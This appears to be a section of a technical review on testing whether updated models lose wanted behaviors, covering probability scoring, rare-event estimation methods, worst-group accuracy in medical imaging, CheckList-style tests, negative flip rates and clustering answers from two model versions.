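One pass through the model gives the probability of every token in the answer, without generating any text. Scoring the answer this way also detects changes that no sample of realistic size would show. If the typical probability per token in a 40-token answer falls from 80% to 70%, the probability of the whole answer falls from about 1 in 7,500 to 1 in 1.6 million.

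A stored example has only one wording. Jones and colleagues note that scoring a fixed sentence misses the same information when the words are in a different order, so the result may not reflect how likely the model is to give useful instructions. Scoring several paraphrases of each example reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

A general change of style also lowers the score, as it may have done for Wu and colleagues' reference solutions. The developer should therefore also score stored answers for behaviors known to be intact, and look for target examples whose probability fell more than it did for these answers. Scoring requires access to the model's token probabilities.

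### Estimating very rare outputs

Researchers have recently tried to estimate rates too low for ordinary sampling, mostly because they worry about rare harmful outputs. Many of their methods use *importance sampling*. The researcher samples from a modified distribution in which the behavior is common, then weights each instance by its probability under the original distribution divided by its probability under the modified one. If a behavior's true rate is one in a million and it appears in half of the modified samples, each instance gets a weight of about two in a million, and averaging over all the samples gives about one in a million.

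*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared methods for estimating rare output probabilities in transformers with one, two and four layers. Wu and Hilton fed each model random strings of tokens, such as Python code fragments or English words, and estimated how often a given token would be its top prediction. The true rates lay between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, and measuring them took 4.3 billion random inputs per distribution. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs of the model. Two forms of importance sampling did best, followed by Quadratic Logit Decomposition, which extrapolates from the model's internal activations without finding any input that produces the token. All three beat plain sampling.

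The setting is very different from the behaviors a developer would list. The tokens of each input were independent of one another, and the "behavior" was a single token. Wu and Hilton name these as the main limitations.

The methods also err in different directions. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) found that, on the same benchmark, importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, while Quadratic Logit Decomposition overestimated them. Their own method was less biased, but its errors varied more from token to token. They conclude that the choice of method should depend on which error does more harm. In a safety audit, underestimating the probability of a harmful output is the dangerous error. In a test for lost behaviors, testers would report a loss that never happened if they got a false zero, and could miss a real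 loss if the estimate was too high.

#### Whole answers

In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) studied whole passages rather than single tokens. They estimated how often an 8-million-parameter model that writes children's stories produces very hard-to-read text. Their method repeatedly cuts a story, lets the model write a new ending, and keeps or rejects the result so that difficult text becomes more common. They then corrected for this bias to recover the original rates. With about 400 million generated tokens, the method estimated probabilities orders of magnitude lower than direct sampling could with the same number.

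Many of the extreme stories were nonsense. One repeats the syllable "ru" dozens of times, which the readability formula treats as a very long word. Someone estimating the rate of a wanted behavior this way would have to read the instances before trusting the estimate. Dorman and colleagues add that the method needs a score that rises smoothly as the text approaches the behavior. A yes-or-no detector doesn't show whether the search is getting closer.

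In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) generate many answers in parallel from the original model instead of sampling from a modified distribution. They pause generation at intervals and sort the unfinished answers into groups. They make extra copies of the answers in groups that look more likely to lead to the behavior, and give each copy a smaller weight. This keeps each group's total weight the same and the estimate unbiased.

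The method's efficiency depends on how well the sorting works. For a toxic story that one prompt produced about once in 80,000 attempts, the best version in the main comparison was about twice as efficient as plain sampling. When Liu and colleagues sorted by the toxicity score alone, the method was less than half as efficient as plain sampling. The method is also useful when definitions are still changing, because testers can reuse the stored samples. When Liu and colleagues widened the definition of "toxic" after the run, the estimates from three versions stayed within about 2% of the reference, while two methods that had tuned their sampling to the original definition were off by about 60%.

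#### From a small set of prompts to a large one

Jones and colleagues addressed a different gap, the one between the few hundred prompts in a test and the huge number in real use. For each prompt, they measured the probability p of a harmful output and converted it into a score, −ln(−ln p). Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls roughly linearly as the score rises. They fitted a line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extended it to estimate the highest p in a much larger set of prompts.

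In tests on dangerous chemical and biological instructions, Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast results for 90,000. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. The forecasts depend heavily on which prompts happen to be in the small test, and are valid only if later prompts resemble the earlier ones. Jones and colleagues checked them only up to a thousandfold increase in the number of prompts.

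The method does not require the output to be harmful. A developer could make the same forecast for a wanted behavior in both models and check whether at least one of 100,000 users would still be likely to see it.

### Hidden subgroups and behavioral checklists

Medical researchers found the same problem in classifiers, which sort images instead of generating them. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues examined a model that detects pneumothorax (collapsed lung) in chest X-rays in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019). They measured the model's performance by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random image with the condition above a random one without it.

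| Pneumothorax cases | AUC |
|---|---|
| All | 0.87 |
| With a chest drain | 0.94 |
| Without a chest drain | 0.77 |

A chest drain treats the condition, and 80% of the test cases already had one, so the overall figure mostly reflected the patients who needed the model least. The model did worst on untreated patients, whose lives may be in danger.

Reporting results by subgroup has become a common recommendation in medicine. *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes*, a review of AI in cancer pathology, calls for error rates and confidence intervals for each subgroup. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* describes evaluation on subsets as an important requirement for approval by the US Food and Drug Administration.

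Machine learning researchers summarize this with *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on whichever group the model handles worst. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) is a standard reference on training models to improve it. Under ordinary training, worst-group accuracy can be far below average accuracy. *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* (2023) reports an average of 95.3% and a worst-group accuracy of 44.9% on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, and 98.1% and 70.7% on Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) uses worst-group accuracy to choose settings and to decide when to stop training.

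A minimum is noisier than an average. The 44.9% figure has a margin of 5.3 points, compared with 0.1 for the 95.3% figure, and the worst retention in a list of behaviors is similarly noisy. If the list includes enough rare behaviors, one will fall to zero by chance, so the worst figure should appear alongside the count it is based on.

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, came closest to the procedure described here. Their tool, CheckList, borrows from software testing. The user fills in a grid whose rows are abilities, such as handling negation or names, and whose columns are three kinds of test:

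- **Minimum functionality:** simple cases with a known right answer.
- **Invariance:** changes that should not affect the output, such as swapping one city for another.
- **Directional expectation:** changes that should move the output in a known direction.

Templates generate hundreds of cases from one idea, and each test has its own failure rate. RoBERTa, a language model trained to classify text as positive or negative, was right 94.8% of the time on a standard test but failed 54.8% of cases such as "Do I think the pilot was fantastic? No." In a user study, people who used CheckList wrote twice as many tests as people who didn't, and found almost three times as many bugs.

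### How developers test updates for losses

In research on model updates, a *negative flip* is a question that the old model answers correctly and the new one gets wrong. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) defines the negative flip rate as the share of the old model's correct answers that flip, which is one minus retention. The paper found no signal that predicts the flips in every setting, so a developer has to rerun the old cases on the new model to find them.

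*Distributionally Robust Group Backwards Compatibility* (2021) applied the idea to groups. It trained a second model on the first model's data plus many extra examples from a single group, to show which groups lose correct answers when the data shifts. Other researchers try to prevent flips during training. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes earlier work that treats an update as an optimization problem with a limit, possibly zero, on the negative flip rate.

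*The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) had successive language models judge whether documents answer a search query. Moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 lost 6.7% of the correct judgments, and moving back lost 21.8%. A second prompt produced much higher loss rates for nearly all the model families.

*Alteron* (2026) is a testing tool for text classifiers that runs every version of a classifier on the same stored cases. In a pilot with three successive updates, 81 comparisons produced 16 warnings, 11 of them serious enough to block a release. Compressing the model by storing its numbers less precisely caused only one.

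Most of this work measures whether a model still gets particular items right. That suits classifiers, but it can miss a rare behavior in a generative model. *No Universal Signal* used one answer per question, generated by always taking the most probable token. A behavior that appears in 2% of answers is never the most probable one, so this method can't detect it in the old model or its loss in the new one. A flip can also reflect a small change in probability, such as the old answer dropping from 51% to 49%. Testing for a rare behavior requires repeated sampling or stored examples.

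### Losses that nobody listed

The main objection is that nobody can list every behavior worth keeping. Ribeiro and colleagues call their own list of abilities a starting point, and Oakden-Rayner and colleagues write that a list of subgroups is limited by what its author understands. They found the chest-drain problem without a list, when a radiologist read through the model's mistakes and noticed that many of the missed cases had no drain. The equivalent for a language model is reading answers from both models side by side, but a person who reads a few hundred will probably miss a behavior that appears in one of every thousand.

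Software can do some of the searching. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues grouped the X-rays of each condition by the classifier's internal features and compared the group with the most errors to the one with the fewest. For pneumothorax, 84% of the images in the low-error group showed a drain, against 17% in the high-error group, a difference that anyone looking at the images would soon notice. For X-rays of bones and joints, the groups hardly differed, with metal hardware in 29% of one and 26% of the other, even though the model was much better at images with hardware.

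A developer can adapt this to two versions of a generative model:

1. Pool equal numbers of answers from the old and new models and compute an embedding for each.
2. Sort the embeddings into clusters without using the information about which model wrote what.
3. Count each model's answers in every cluster, and flag the clusters where the shares differ by more than chance allows, given the number of clusters.
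4. Read the flagged answers and write a rule for what they have in common.
5. Add the new behavior to the list and test it on fresh answers, since the first set suggested it.

Bohacek and colleagues use a similar method to search for concepts missing from generated images, but with 32,000 automatically found features instead of clusters. Correcting for that many tests requires surprisingly few extra answers. For a behavior expected in 2% of answers, the number needed rises from 149 to 662.

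Clusters that are too broad are a bigger problem, since they can hide a loss just as the merged category of minority opinions did. Suppose each model gives 2,000 answers, and a behavior falls from 40 to none. If the behavior has its own cluster, the loss is obvious. If the cluster also holds 200 similar answers from the old model and 240 from the new one, both totals are 240 and the loss isn't flagged. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) explains why this can happen even with a good network. Training teaches a network to ignore differences that don't matter for its task, so those differences can't separate the clusters. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) adds that failures in medical imaging often don't correspond to recorded information such as a patient's age or sex, so sorting by those records can't fully replace clustering.

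Aggregate scores need no list of behaviors, and they are also better than any of these methods at detecting a broad loss made up of many small ones. Suppose a model has 1,000 behaviors, each making up 0.1% of its answers, and an update removes half of them and doubles the share of the rest. In 1,000 answers, the old model shows about 632 different behaviors and the new one about 432. Chance would move either count by only about ten, so the overall loss is clear. But the old model showed each lost behavior only about once in those 1,000 answers, which is too few for the developer to tell whether any particular behavior was lost. To confirm the losses one by one, with a correction for 1,000 tests, the developer would need about 15,000 answers from each model.
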